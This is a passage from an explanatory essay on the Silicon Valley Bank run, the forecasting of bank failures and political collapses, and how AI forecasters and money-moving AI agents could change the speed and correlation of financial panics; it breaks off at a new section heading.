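Some of the people who hastened the run publicly presented themselves as protecting their own money. American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?* describes venture capitalists and founders announcing on Twitter that they were withdrawing their money. There is little evidence about their private reasoning. An investor who advises a company has a duty to that company, not to the bank, so telling it to withdraw was ordinary prudence. In Diamond's model, withdrawing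 would have been right even for someone who thought the bank was sound, as long as they expected enough others to withdraw.

The people who set off the run on Silicon Valley Bank may not have expected it to fail by Friday. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, was among those that advised companies to withdraw, but Thiel later said he still had $50 million of his own in the bank when it closed. This is only his account, and he had reason to distance himself from the collapse. If it is accurate, though, someone close to the start of the run misjudged its speed.

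The bank could collapse without anyone wanting it to. Each adviser could reason that one firm's money would make little difference to a bank with $166 billion in deposits. That reasoning, though correct for most advisers individually, was badly wrong for all of them together, much as it is for Havel's greengrocer.

### Did Twitter cause it?

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) analysed roughly 5.4 million tweets about publicly traded banks, posted from the start of 2023 to 14 March, according to Fortune (2023). The researchers measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run, then compared the banks' share prices during it.

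Measuring Twitter activity beforehand was sensible because people tweet more about a bank once it is in trouble, so a simple comparison during the crisis would confuse cause and effect. The third of banks with the most earlier Twitter activity lost 6.6 percentage points more of their market value than the others. Differences in bond losses and uninsured deposits did not account for the gap. These banks also tended to lose more uninsured deposits in the first three months of the year. *Social media as a Bank Run Catalyst* also reports that during the run, more Twitter conversation about a bank in a given hour predicted falls in its share price, especially if its balance sheet was already weak.

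That pattern fits Goldstein and Pauzner's theory better than it fits the idea that rumours destroy sound banks. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*, likewise argue that the tweets destabilised other banks with weak balance sheets. However, banks that people tweet about may differ in other ways, such as having more technology customers, who would have been nervous that week even without Twitter.

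By contrast, a review that the Federal Reserve commissioned from the consulting firm Starling found no evidence that social media started or accelerated the run on Silicon Valley Bank (Once, 2026). According to a September 2026 summary by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, 96 percent of the social media activity about the run came after the bank's failure was inevitable.

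The figure is hard to assess because the Federal Reserve has not released the full report. It depends on when the bank's failure became inevitable, and readers can't check from the summary how the analysts chose that moment. If they chose Wednesday's announcement, nearly every tweet would count as too late. The number of tweets is also a poor measure of their influence in a cascade, because a few early messages from well-known investors could matter more than a million later ones from spectators.

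Moreover, Cookson and colleagues' main result is about share prices across many banks, while the review is about withdrawals from one. Twitter could have spread alarm to other banks without being necessary for the run on Silicon Valley Bank, where a close circle of investors could reach most large customers by phone, email or private chat. The Federal Reserve's own 2023 review blamed both social media and this network of investors. The network seems the safer explanation for the speed of Thursday's run because it would have worked without public posts.

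### What 160 years of failures look like

One run cannot show why banks usually fail, so Correia and colleagues assembled the accounts of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. The data from before 1934 are especially useful because there was no federal deposit insurance then. If panics often destroyed healthy banks, it should have happened in those years.

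Failing banks deteriorated slowly. Their assets typically grew by about a third after inflation between ten and three years before failure, then shrank. In modern failures, the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly rose by 10 percentage points in the five years before the bank failed. Failing banks also came to depend on expensive funding that lenders could withdraw quickly, such as loans from other financial firms.

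The researchers turned these signs into a forecast using only figures available at the time. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the forecast rated a randomly chosen bank that failed within the next year as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that didn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. The forecast scored about 86 percent before deposit insurance and 95 percent in the modern period, and it did almost as well on years not used to build it. Predicting failure within five years was harder, with scores of 74 and 83 percent.

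This is very strong evidence that random runs on healthy banks are not the usual cause of failure, but it is a weaker guide to whether a particular bank will fail. In the modern period, about 34 banks in 10,000 failed in a typical year. If a forecaster accepts false alarms for 10 percent of the surviving banks, the model identifies 92 percent of the failures, or about 31 of the 34. It also flags almost 1,000 banks that will still be open a year later, so only about three warnings in a hundred are right. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

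Among banks in the worst 5 percent for both losses and dependence on expensive funding, 27 percent failed within three years, before and after deposit insurance. The average rate was 2.5 percent before and 1 percent after. Even so, most of these weak banks survived the three years.

### Runs as the last stage of failure

Runs were common before deposit insurance. A quarter of the banks that failed between 1880 and 1934 had lost more than 20 percent of their deposits since their last published report. But the forecast was as accurate for these failures as for the rest, so the banks that suffered runs were visibly weak too.

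Failed banks may have been weak but still able to pay, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's theory, or already insolvent. To find out which, Correia and colleagues looked at how much officials recovered by selling failed banks' assets. Before 1934, officials recovered only 52 percent of the assets' book value, on average. If a bank had $100 of assets and $85 of deposits, a $52 recovery would leave depositors $33 short. If that bank was solvent before it closed, closing it must have destroyed about a third of its assets' book value.

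Closing a bank destroys some value, because its managers know its borrowers better than any buyer does. Runs on weak but solvent banks would explain less than 8 percent of the failures if closing a bank destroyed none of its value, and 22 percent if it destroyed 20 percent, which the researchers consider extreme. Bank examiners at the time blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 2 percent of the failures they classified, and mostly blamed losses, fraud or a bad economy.

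The study counts a bank as failed only if the government appointed someone to take it over. This leaves out the many banks that stopped paying out cash during nineteenth-century panics and later reopened, as well as others that survived with help from neighbouring banks. Some of these may have been healthy banks that suffered a run. The evidence therefore shows that runs seldom caused healthy banks to fail, but it cannot show that healthy banks seldom suffered runs.

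Part of the improvement in scores from 86 to 95 percent may reflect slow closures. Since 1934 supervisors have largely decided when a bank closes, and they often wait. Insured depositors even move money into failing banks, which tend to offer higher interest rates. When a bank stays open long after its accounts have turned bad, its failure is easy to predict.

Weak bank finances also helped predict waves of failures. A forecast based on the previous year's figures explained about 40 percent of the variation in the yearly failure rate across the full record, and about 81 percent since 1970. In the Great Depression, more banks failed than it predicted. These extra failures may be the best evidence in the data that banks caused one another to fail, through forced sales or spreading fear, though the model could also have missed part of the damage to their loans.

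### Slow depositors and fast ones

Depositors often had reason to leave failing banks earlier than they did. Before deposit insurance, they lost 34 percent of their money on average when a bank failed, so they had good reason to watch for trouble. In nearly half of those failures, the bank's accounts from the year before already implied a risk of failure above 20 percent over three years. Correia and colleagues calculated how much extra interest depositors should have demanded for bearing such risks. At between a fifth and a half of the failing banks, it was more than 5 percentage points a year, but hardly any bank paid that much. The researchers conclude that many depositors were not monitoring their banks.

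Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank also moved slowly for most of a year, then rushed to withdraw on 9 March. Banks that failed during the Depression, before the national bank holiday of March 1933, lost an average of 21 percent of their deposits between their last report and their closure. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than that in a day. The older figures cover longer periods, so some Depression banks may have lost deposits as quickly on a single day. But the volume of withdrawal requests on the second day would have been hard to match when customers had to wait at a counter for a teller to count the money.

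This slowness is part of why bank failures can be forecast. In Goldstein and Pauzner's theory, depositors react to bad news at once, so a weak bank would fail soon after its first bad report, leaving little time to predict the failure. Inattentive depositors leave months or years between the first signs of trouble and the failure, and forecasters need that time. If depositors became more alert, the same banks might still fail, but with less warning.

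### Which bank, and which day

The best forecasts identify a group of banks in danger, and most failures come from that group, but this depends on measuring the right things. The main modern measures in *Failing Banks* are profits and reliance on time deposits and borrowed money. Silicon Valley Bank was still reporting profits, held more capital than most of its peers by the usual regulatory measure, and got most of its funding from ordinary deposits. Those measures alone would probably have made it look fairly safe. Its weaknesses were unrecorded bond losses and uninsured depositors. This information was just as public, but fewer people were combining it.

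In hindsight, large bond losses combined with many uninsured deposits look like an obvious warning. A list of such banks drawn up in early 2023 would have had Silicon Valley Bank near the top, but it would also have included banks that lost much of their market value that March and are still open.

Nobody could have used such a list to predict that the run would come on 9 March. The bank had been in danger for about a year, and the run could plausibly have started with the newspaper article in February, or not until the summer. An announcement made with the new investors already signed up might have postponed or prevented it. A bank's financial accounts do not contain such details.

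A deeper obstacle to predicting the day is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, as Kuran pointed out about revolutions. If customers believe that a bank will fail on Friday, they will want to withdraw their money on Thursday. Knowing that, each of them will want to withdraw on Wednesday, and so on back to the moment of the announcement. A private forecast avoids this problem, but even the traders who had the most to gain from one did not get the timing right. Those who began betting against the bank in the spring of 2022 were right about its weakness but waited most of a year for it to collapse.

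Supervisors didn't need to predict the date of a run on Silicon Valley Bank, because their job was to get its problems fixed before one happened. In March 2019, examiners noted that its funding was concentrated and could leave at short notice. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in *Key Takeaways*, from its 2023 review, that it still rated the bank's liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) as strong from 2017 to 2021. The bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. Supervisors issued a formal finding about its exposure to interest rates in November 2022 and planned to lower its rating, but it collapsed before they had done so.

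Bowman's account of the Starling review is harsher. The review concluded that staff "knew, or should have known" about the vulnerabilities by March 2022. Examiners had come to feel that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong. The 2023 review partly blamed the slow supervision on looser rules for mid-sized banks after 2018, while Bowman said those rules had not caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new report an attempt to rewrite history to justify further deregulation. Before it appeared, a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website had questioned its cost, since the government had already reviewed the failure at least three times.

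According to both reviews, the danger was visible in time to act. If supervisors had publicly forced the bank to raise money in the spring of 2022, the news might have frightened the same customers. But investors would have had much less reason to refuse to invest, because the bank's hidden loss on its long-term bonds had been about $1.3 billion at the end of 2021, less than a tenth of what it became.

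## How well collapses can be forecast

Identifying which governments are vulnerable to collapse is a separate task from predicting when one will fall, and the same is true of banks. People who disagree about whether revolutions are predictable often have different tasks in mind.

### The argument over the Soviet Union

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, social scientists had to ask why neither they nor other experts had expected it. Lipset and Bence (1994) examined that question in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*. A year later, the *American Journal of Sociology* published a debate about whether anyone could have done better.

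Kuran (1995) argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions would keep surprising people because those who live under a repressive government hide the opinions a forecaster most needs to know. He still thought observers could identify the countries where a revolution was possible, much as geologists can map a fault without predicting when the next earthquake will happen.

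The sociologist Randall Collins disagreed, citing his own record. He had predicted the decline of the Soviet empire in an essay written around 1980 and published in a 1986 book. His theory relied on geography and resources, not opinions. According to a summary by the blogger Welsh, Collins held that a state tends to expand if it and its allies have more resources than their rivals, or if it sits at the edge of a region. By 1980 the Soviet Union had rivals on several sides, and together they were much richer. According to *On collapse of USSR*, a 1998 message on a scholars' mailing list, his theory also held that an overextended empire that loses foreign wars loses authority at home, and specialists on the Soviet Union thought he was "nuts".

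On the same mailing list, Sanderson (1995) confirmed that Collins had made the prediction in advance, but thought it might have been luck. One successful prediction isn't enough to tell. The theory described changes over decades, so it gave no reason to expect the collapse in 1991 rather than 2010. Collins also thought that only a stronger economy had saved the United States from a similar fate after Vietnam. He may have been right, but a theory is hard to test when its failures can be explained this easily. Other people had predicted the Soviet Union's end for reasons that turned out to be wrong. In 1970, for example, the dissident Andrei Amalrik expected a war with China to break it up.

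Charles Tilly, the third main contributor, rejected the search for a general model of revolution. He wanted researchers to explain how one step led to the next in particular cases. Alejandro Portes, who commented on all three articles, observed that sociologists had explained past revolutions persuasively but had done much worse at anticipating new ones.

Chazel (2003), in *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions* ("On the question of the unpredictability of revolutions"), sides with those who would explain revolutions without trying to predict them. He discusses three conditions that the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed as a basis for prediction: a state losing control of its resources and its ability to get people to obey, elites that have turned against the state and one another, and a large population ready to protest. Chazel accepts that a country acquiring all three has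 moved towards revolution, but objects that nobody can tell whether a protest movement will actually form. That is a good argument against forecasting dates, but a list of vulnerable countries can be drawn up without knowing whether a movement will form, because it only has to identify countries that have moved towards revolution.

### A list from 1997

Few scholars have published such a list early enough to check it. Foran (1997), in *The future of revolutions at the fin-de-siècle*, argued that a successful social revolution in a developing country needs five conditions:

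- economic growth that leaves many people worse off
- a repressive state built around one ruler
- a strong culture of opposition
- an economic downturn
- a loosening of control by outside powers

He then judged which conditions were missing in five countries.

In early 1996 Foran thought that Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could fall at any time, though not through a social revolution. Rebels drove Mobutu out in May 1997. Foran expected Saddam Hussein to survive in Iraq unless the army removed him, and Saddam ruled until the American invasion of 2003. Foran thought revolution was unlikely in Iran and even less likely in Cuba, and both governments lasted at least another twenty years.

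Foran expected Hosni Mubarak's party to keep managing a divided opposition in Egypt, but mass protests ended Mubarak's rule in 2011. Foran had also written that a revolution there would require a different relationship between the secular left, the liberals and the Islamists, and people from all three groups stood together in Cairo's Tahrir Square that year. Someone who had kept his list of missing conditions would have known what to watch for, but might have had to wait fourteen years to see it.

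This record is better than Egypt alone suggests, but getting most of five judgements right is less impressive than it sounds because social revolutions are rare. Foran counts about a dozen in the whole twentieth century, so anyone who said "no revolution soon" about five countries chosen at random would probably have been right about all of them.

### Instability two years ahead

A better test needs many countries and many years. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reports the work of the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. The group looked for the start of civil wars, mass killings by governments, and sudden breakdowns of state authority or democracy. Between 1955 and 2003 it found 141 such episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 1.9 percent.

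The researchers used a method from medical research on rare diseases. For each country that became unstable, they randomly picked three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. They compared the four countries as they had been two years before the trouble started. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for instance, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three stable African countries.

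The researchers expected to need a complicated model, but after testing many variables they kept four: the type of political system, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Inequality, ethnic diversity, inflation and oil exports did not significantly improve the model.

The type of political system mattered most. Partial democracies with factionalism, where elections choose the leader but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, were the most dangerous. Other things being equal, their odds of instability were more than 30 times those of full autocracies. The model correctly classified about 80 percent of the countries that became unstable and about 80 percent of those that did not. With data from four years earlier, it was still right about 75 percent of the time.

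Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well this model would have worked for an analyst in 1994, with each year's forecast based only on earlier data. Twenty-one stable countries became unstable from 1995 to 2004, and 18 of them had been in the riskiest fifth of the ranking two years before. That is a strong result for a model with only four variables, although the researchers had chosen those variables partly by looking at the same decade.

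The task force did not count peaceful transitions to democracy as instability, so its list of episodes for 1989 includes Romania but not East Germany, Poland or Czechoslovakia. The model also rates full autocracies, including one-party states, and full democracies as the safest types of government. That may be right on average, but Kuran's theory suggests that some of these autocracies look safe only because nobody dares to protest.

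### Why most alarms are false

A forecaster who is right about 80 percent of countries can still be wrong about nearly every country they warn about. This happens when the *base rate*, or how often an event occurs among the cases under study, is low. Suppose governments collapse in 100 out of 10,000 country-years, and a model catches 80 percent of the collapses but wrongly flags 20 percent of the other country-years. It would give 80 correct warnings and 1,980 false ones.

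| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapse | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms are real, or about one in 26. Stable country-years are so common that the 20 percent the model wrongly flags far outnumber all the collapses. If it wrongly flagged only 5 percent, 14 percent of the alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only 0.8 percent.

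The alarms are still useful. A country with an alarm has a 3.9 percent chance of collapse, about fifteen times the 0.25 percent chance for a country without one.

From 1995 to 2004, the task force's model flagged 251 country-years, and instability began in 18 of them, or about one in 14. It began in only three of the 995 country-years that the model did not flag. In the earlier forecasts of bank failure, only about three warnings in a hundred proved right.

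When Goldstone and colleagues' model was tested on every country from 1995 to 2004, the riskiest tenth contained 14 outbreaks in about 125 country-years, a rate of about 11 percent. Goldstone and colleagues also report that 87 percent of the cases in the riskiest tenth became unstable two years later, but that figure comes from their matched samples, in which a quarter of all cases were unstable by design.

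Some false alarms identify a real danger that did not materialise. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes forecasts of violence in north-eastern Nigeria that proved too high after the army launched an offensive against the Islamist group Boko Haram in February 2015. The short-term trend had changed, but the long-term risk remained. It is reasonable to defend such forecasts by saying that the danger was real, but a forecaster could excuse any mistake this way, so the defence needs evidence such as later violence in the same place.

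### Forecasting closer to the event

The task force model has also become less accurate. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which overthrew autocrats whom the model had rated as safe, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, forecasters have to keep testing their models on new events.

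Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, tried to forecast which leaders were vulnerable and when they would fall. They studied 45 occasions between 2001 and 2014 when leaders gained or lost power outside the normal rules, through coups, revolts or protests. One part of their method uses mostly slow-changing conditions, such as wealth and repression, to estimate whether a country is at risk. The other uses faster-changing conditions, such as protests or resistance in neighbouring countries, to estimate how soon the leader will fall in a country at risk.

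Suppose a country has a 50 percent chance of being at risk, and the leader of a country at risk has a 4 percent chance of falling in any month. The forecast is then 2 percent a month, or about 11 percent over six months (1 − 0.98⁶).

In the test period, Beger and colleagues' combined model was right about 99.2 percent of country-months. Always predicting "no change" would have been right 99.8 percent of the time, because leaders fell in only 8 of 3,772 country-months. Other measures are more informative. The model predicted about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of one.

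In May 2014 Beger and colleagues published each country's odds of an irregular leadership change from April to September of that year. Ukraine was first at 28 percent, then Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19, Yemen at 10, Egypt at 7 and Thailand at 6. The Thai army seized power on 22 May. The odds for the top twenty countries add up to about 1.2 expected changes, so one clear case among them fits the forecast well, though most people would have picked a different country from the list. Burkina Faso was not in the top twenty, but on 31 October, a month after the forecast period ended, mass protests there drove out Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years.

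### Countries with no recent trouble

Many forecasts do well because they predict trouble where there has already been trouble. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) examined outbreaks of armed violence in about 190 countries, month by month. The chance of an outbreak is close to 40 percent right after a conflict ends, but about 0.2 percent after ten peaceful years.

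A forecast that used only a country's history of violence had an AUC of 0.92. AUC is the measure that Correia and colleagues used for banks, and guessing scores 0.5 on it. For countries with ten years of peace, the forecast scored only 0.53.

News coverage helped forecast violence in these long-peaceful countries. Mueller and Rauh used a program to sort the words in more than four million newspaper articles into 30 topics, then measured each topic's share of the coverage of each country. Before violence broke out in the long-peaceful countries, newspapers wrote almost twice as much as usual about terrorism and less than usual about trade and the economy. A forecast based on these changes scored 0.79 for these countries, and a version that looked a year ahead scored 0.73.

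This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to foresee surprises, but the events are much smaller than collapses, since a single death in battle counts as an outbreak. Because the base rate is 0.2 percent, nearly all alarms for peaceful countries would still be false.

Research on forecasting armed conflict is less encouraging. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) reports that one leading approach catches well under half of conflicts, and that it scores well overall mostly because conflict is rare. In 2023 the Peace Research Institute Oslo launched a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict. As of February 2025, the organisers' own benchmark was ahead of every entrant, both for whole countries and for smaller areas.

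*The geometry of conflict* (2026) suggests why conflict models are so bad at predicting new outbreaks. A model trained to minimize average error tends not to predict rare events, since predicting peace is nearly always right. The paper proposes giving models extra credit for correctly predicting new conflicts in quiet areas. That would produce more false alarms, which may be worth it when the purpose is prevention.

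### Financial crises

Forecasters have done better with financial crises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It looked for three-year periods in which credit growth was in the top fifth of all cases and price growth was in the top third, either for business lending and share prices or for household lending and house prices.

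When credit and prices had both grown unusually fast, the chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40 percent. When neither had, it was about 7 percent. The researchers take this as evidence against the view that crises come without warning.

Financial warnings are much more reliable than political ones, partly because financial crises are more common. Lenders also report how much they lend, and anyone can look up share and house prices, while people under a dictatorship hide their opinions. Even so, no crisis followed within three years after about 60 percent of the warnings. A central banker who restrained lending after every boom would often seem to have slowed the economy for nothing. Three years is also a long time for an investor who wants to know when to sell.

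### Slower recovery as a warning

Another approach is to look for signs that any system might show as it approaches a tipping point. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes the best-known one, which is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

In Brummitt and colleagues' equation for protests, the level of protest, x, changes at the rate −x³ + x + a, where a is the pressure on the country. Negative values of x mean quiet, and a country tips into revolt when a passes about 0.385. Near the resting level of x, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1.

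| Pressure (a) | Resting level (x) | Rate of recovery | Time for a small disturbance to halve | Size of push that tips the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.11 |

Just before the tipping point, recovery takes about ten times as long as it does with no pressure. As recovery slows, each week's level of protest becomes more like the last week's, and the swings get larger because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Both changes can be measured statistically.

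In one experiment, Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and found warning signs more than a year before its food web changed. They had frequent measurements and a second, undisturbed lake for comparison, but a country such as France has no undisturbed copy to compare it with.

A country can also collapse without any such warning. At a pressure of 0.30 in the table, a country still recovers fairly quickly from small disturbances, but a push of 0.45 is enough to tip it. A foreign protector's sudden departure could be a push of that size. In Kuran's model there may be nothing to measure, because public opposition stays at zero until the revolution begins. Police can also end each protest quickly by force, which would look like a fast recovery whatever the public thought.

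The signs can also appear when no tipping point is near. Swings in protest may grow because food prices have become less stable, for example, or because newspapers have started to report smaller protests. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the ones that had collapsed by chance. These often seemed to show warning signs beforehand, because a run of bad luck that ends in collapse resembles a slow recovery. Anyone who looks for warning signs only in the histories of collapsed governments would risk mistaking bad luck for an approaching tipping point.

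### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that learning an outcome makes people think it was more likely beforehand. He gave people a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who weren't told how it ended put the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked how likely this had been beforehand, put it at more than half. People who were told of a different outcome also gave higher estimates for the outcome they had heard about.

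Participants also judged different facts in the account to be important depending on the ending they were given. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they could not. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Later, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

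Hindsight bias is especially strong after a revolution. Kuran observed in 1989 that a revolution exposes conflicts people had hidden, which makes the outcome look inevitable.

Studying only collapses that happened causes a separate error, known as selection bias, which can make a common condition look like a powerful warning sign. Suppose food prices had risen sharply before 90 of the 100 collapses in the earlier example, but also in 60 percent of the country-years without a collapse. Prices would then have risen sharply in 6,030 country-years, only 90 of them with a collapse. A country with rising food prices would have a 1.5 percent chance of collapse, hardly more than the 1 percent average. Foran's finding that an economic downturn preceded virtually all successful social revolutions has the same weakness unless one also counts the downturns that no revolution followed. The task force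 avoided this error by including stable countries from the start.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of studying only false alarms. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) counts at least fifteen times since 1848 when people announced the final crisis of capitalism, and none of these crises ended it. This record is a good reason to distrust the next announcement, but it is weak evidence that the system is safe. Ova calculates that if each crisis had an independent 18 percent chance of causing collapse, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the fifteen did. The sample is also selective, since it consists of crises that someone chose to remember as false alarms.

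### People and AI as forecasters

Human forecasters can use information that doesn't fit into a statistical model, such as a general's mood or a rumour about unpaid wages. A presentation by the consultancy Parus Analytics reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were about as accurate as the task force's model and another system funded by the American government. Forecasters and models may face the same limit, because neither can observe what people would do if others acted first.

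AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus, based on questions from May to August 2026.

A tie between AI and human forecasters on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how they compare on sudden collapses, because a few months of questions will include few collapses, if any. AI forecasters may have an advantage in countries that have long been peaceful, since they can read far more local news than any person, and Mueller and Rauh found that news was what helped forecasts for such countries. But reading more news won't reveal opinions that nobody has dared to publish.

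Testing AI models on past collapses is not reliable. A model trained on text from 2025 has reports of Assad's fall in December 2024 in its training data. If asked to forecast his fall from evidence available in November 2024, it may be unable to ignore the outcome, like the people in Fischhoff's experiment. A fair test requires forecasts made before the event, and collapses are so rare that collecting enough forecasts could take many years.

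### Forecasts that are useful anyway

Because dates are hard to predict, forecasters can give probabilities instead, such as a 7 percent chance that a government will fall within two years. Even a chance that low can be a good reason to act. Mueller and Rauh weigh the cost of preventing a conflict against the cost of failing to, taking into account how often prevention works. Suppose a collapse would cost 100, preventive action costs 1, and the action works one time in four. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of collapse is above 4 percent. A government would be right to act on every 7 percent warning, even though in 93 of 100 cases no collapse would have happened anyway.

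An average can also leave out the most important risk. PRIO asked entrants in its competition for a range of outcomes with a probability for each, because a region where ten deaths are expected next month may also have a small chance of a thousand.

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a government's foreign protector will leave this year. The government has a 40 percent chance of falling if the protector leaves and a 2 percent chance if it stays. The overall chance is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2, or 9.6 percent. If the protector announces its departure, forecasters can raise their estimate to 40 percent that day without having to work it out in a crisis. The American warning in April 2021 that the Afghan government would struggle without foreign support was a conditional forecast.

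One event cannot show whether a probability was right. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a forecaster had given Assad a 3 percent chance of losing power that year. His fall would not prove the forecast wrong. If the forecaster had given the same chance to a hundred rulers, the forecast would have been good if about three had fallen and far too low if twenty had.

Even with many cases, the choice of score matters. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a collapse as 1 and no collapse as 0. Lower scores are better. Three forecasters might judge 1,000 country-years that include ten collapses as follows:

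| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 percent for every country-year | 0.0100 |
| 1 percent for every country-year | 0.0099 |
| 8 percent for 100 country-years (8 collapses) and 0.2 percent for the other 900 (2 collapses) | 0.0094 |

The third forecaster found eight of the ten collapses in a tenth of the cases, but scores only slightly better than someone who always says "never". A logarithmic score separates them more clearly. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so when a government falls, a 1 percent forecast gets a much larger penalty than an 8 percent one. The third forecaster's total penalty is a quarter lower than the second's. The first forecaster's is infinite, because they gave zero probability to a collapse that happened.

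## How AI could change the speed and spread of financial panics

Because most depositors are slow to react, supervisors often have months or years of warning before a bank fails. AI could shorten that warning time. A program that reads every bank's financial statements on the day they appear and moves its owner's savings that night would behave much more like the alert depositors in Goldstein and Pauzner's theory than most people do.

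Faster technology has changed panics before. The economist Danielsson (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that the telegraph cable of 1866 cut the delay between the London and New York markets from about ten days to nothing. Even without AI, programs that sold shares automatically as prices fell contributed to the crash of October 1987, and funds that followed the same strategies all sold at once in August 2007.

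### Running or staying

Danielsson argues that a bank tries to make money on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day cares only about surviving. A bank's cash management department is already one of the heaviest users of AI in banking, so AI may help the bank choose between holding its positions and getting out. If the shock is mild, the bank does best to hold, or even to buy from people who are panicking, and AI that recognises this will calm the market. If the shock looks fatal, the bank does best to get out before everyone else.

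Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe, while their likelihood depends on how well the authorities engage with AI. Speed matters because rescues take time. Silicon Valley Bank had only a day to line up assets to borrow against, and it could not line up enough. Bill Foster, an American congressman who worries about bank runs by AI agents, told Banking Dive that the Federal Reserve can't stop a run using a bank's three-month-old financial report.

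Danielsson also argues that AI systems have the least data on the rare days that matter most. People trust the systems more each time they do well on an ordinary day, then rely on them in a crisis unlike anything in the data. This is plausible, but no such crisis has happened yet.

### Many depositors with one adviser

In Diamond's example, 25 of a bank's 100 depositors need their money early, and waiting stops being worthwhile once more than 56 withdraw. Suppose each of the other 75 asks an AI system whether the bank is sound, and each system has a 5 percent chance of wrongly answering no. If the errors are independent, about four people withdraw by mistake and the bank survives. If all 75 use the same system and get the same answer, there is a 5 percent chance that they all withdraw by mistake and the bank fails, and otherwise none of them do. The average number of mistakes is the same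 in both cases.

If 25 people used each of three systems with independent errors, the bank would fail only when at least two systems were wrong at once, a chance of about 0.7 percent. The chance would be higher with real systems, because their makers train them on much the same data.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in November 2024 that AI may amplify weaknesses including market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers, according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes how the FSB raised the small number of suppliers again a year later. Danielsson adds that supervisors mostly have to buy from the same suppliers as the banks. Banks and supervisors would then all miss any danger that the shared model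 misses, and the supervisors might take this agreement as evidence of safety.

Human depositors don't always judge independently either. Start-ups that share an investor may all act on the same advice, which helped cause the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

### Agents that move money

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes agents that compare interest rates, move idle cash to whichever bank pays more, and bring it back in time to pay bills. Chinese savers did something similar without agents, moving $268 billion into Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund, within four years of its launch in 2013.

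AI agents that move customers' money to higher-paying accounts could weaken banks before any panic began, because banks profit from customers who leave money in accounts that pay no interest. American law restricts weaker banks from taking deposits through brokers, since that money leaves easily, but an agent can do a broker's job without the bank knowing.

But agents could also prevent runs. Someone with $1 million in one American bank normally has $750,000 uninsured. An agent could spread the money evenly across four banks, leaving its owner almost no reason to run on any of them. The effect would depend largely on whether owners asked their agents for the highest interest or the most safety.

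Bankers disagree about how much money AI agents will move. CeFPro's *Bank Chiefs Dismiss AI Threat to Deposits* (2026) reports that the heads of several large American banks dismissed the threat from AI to their deposits in June 2026. Yet bank executives in a survey of 402 respondents, reported by S&P Global, saw AI financial advice as a threat to their deposits. Chief executives speaking under their own names have to reassure investors, which survey respondents may not need to do. The chief executives were also talking about customers who want better interest rates, and said little about panics.

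### Rumours

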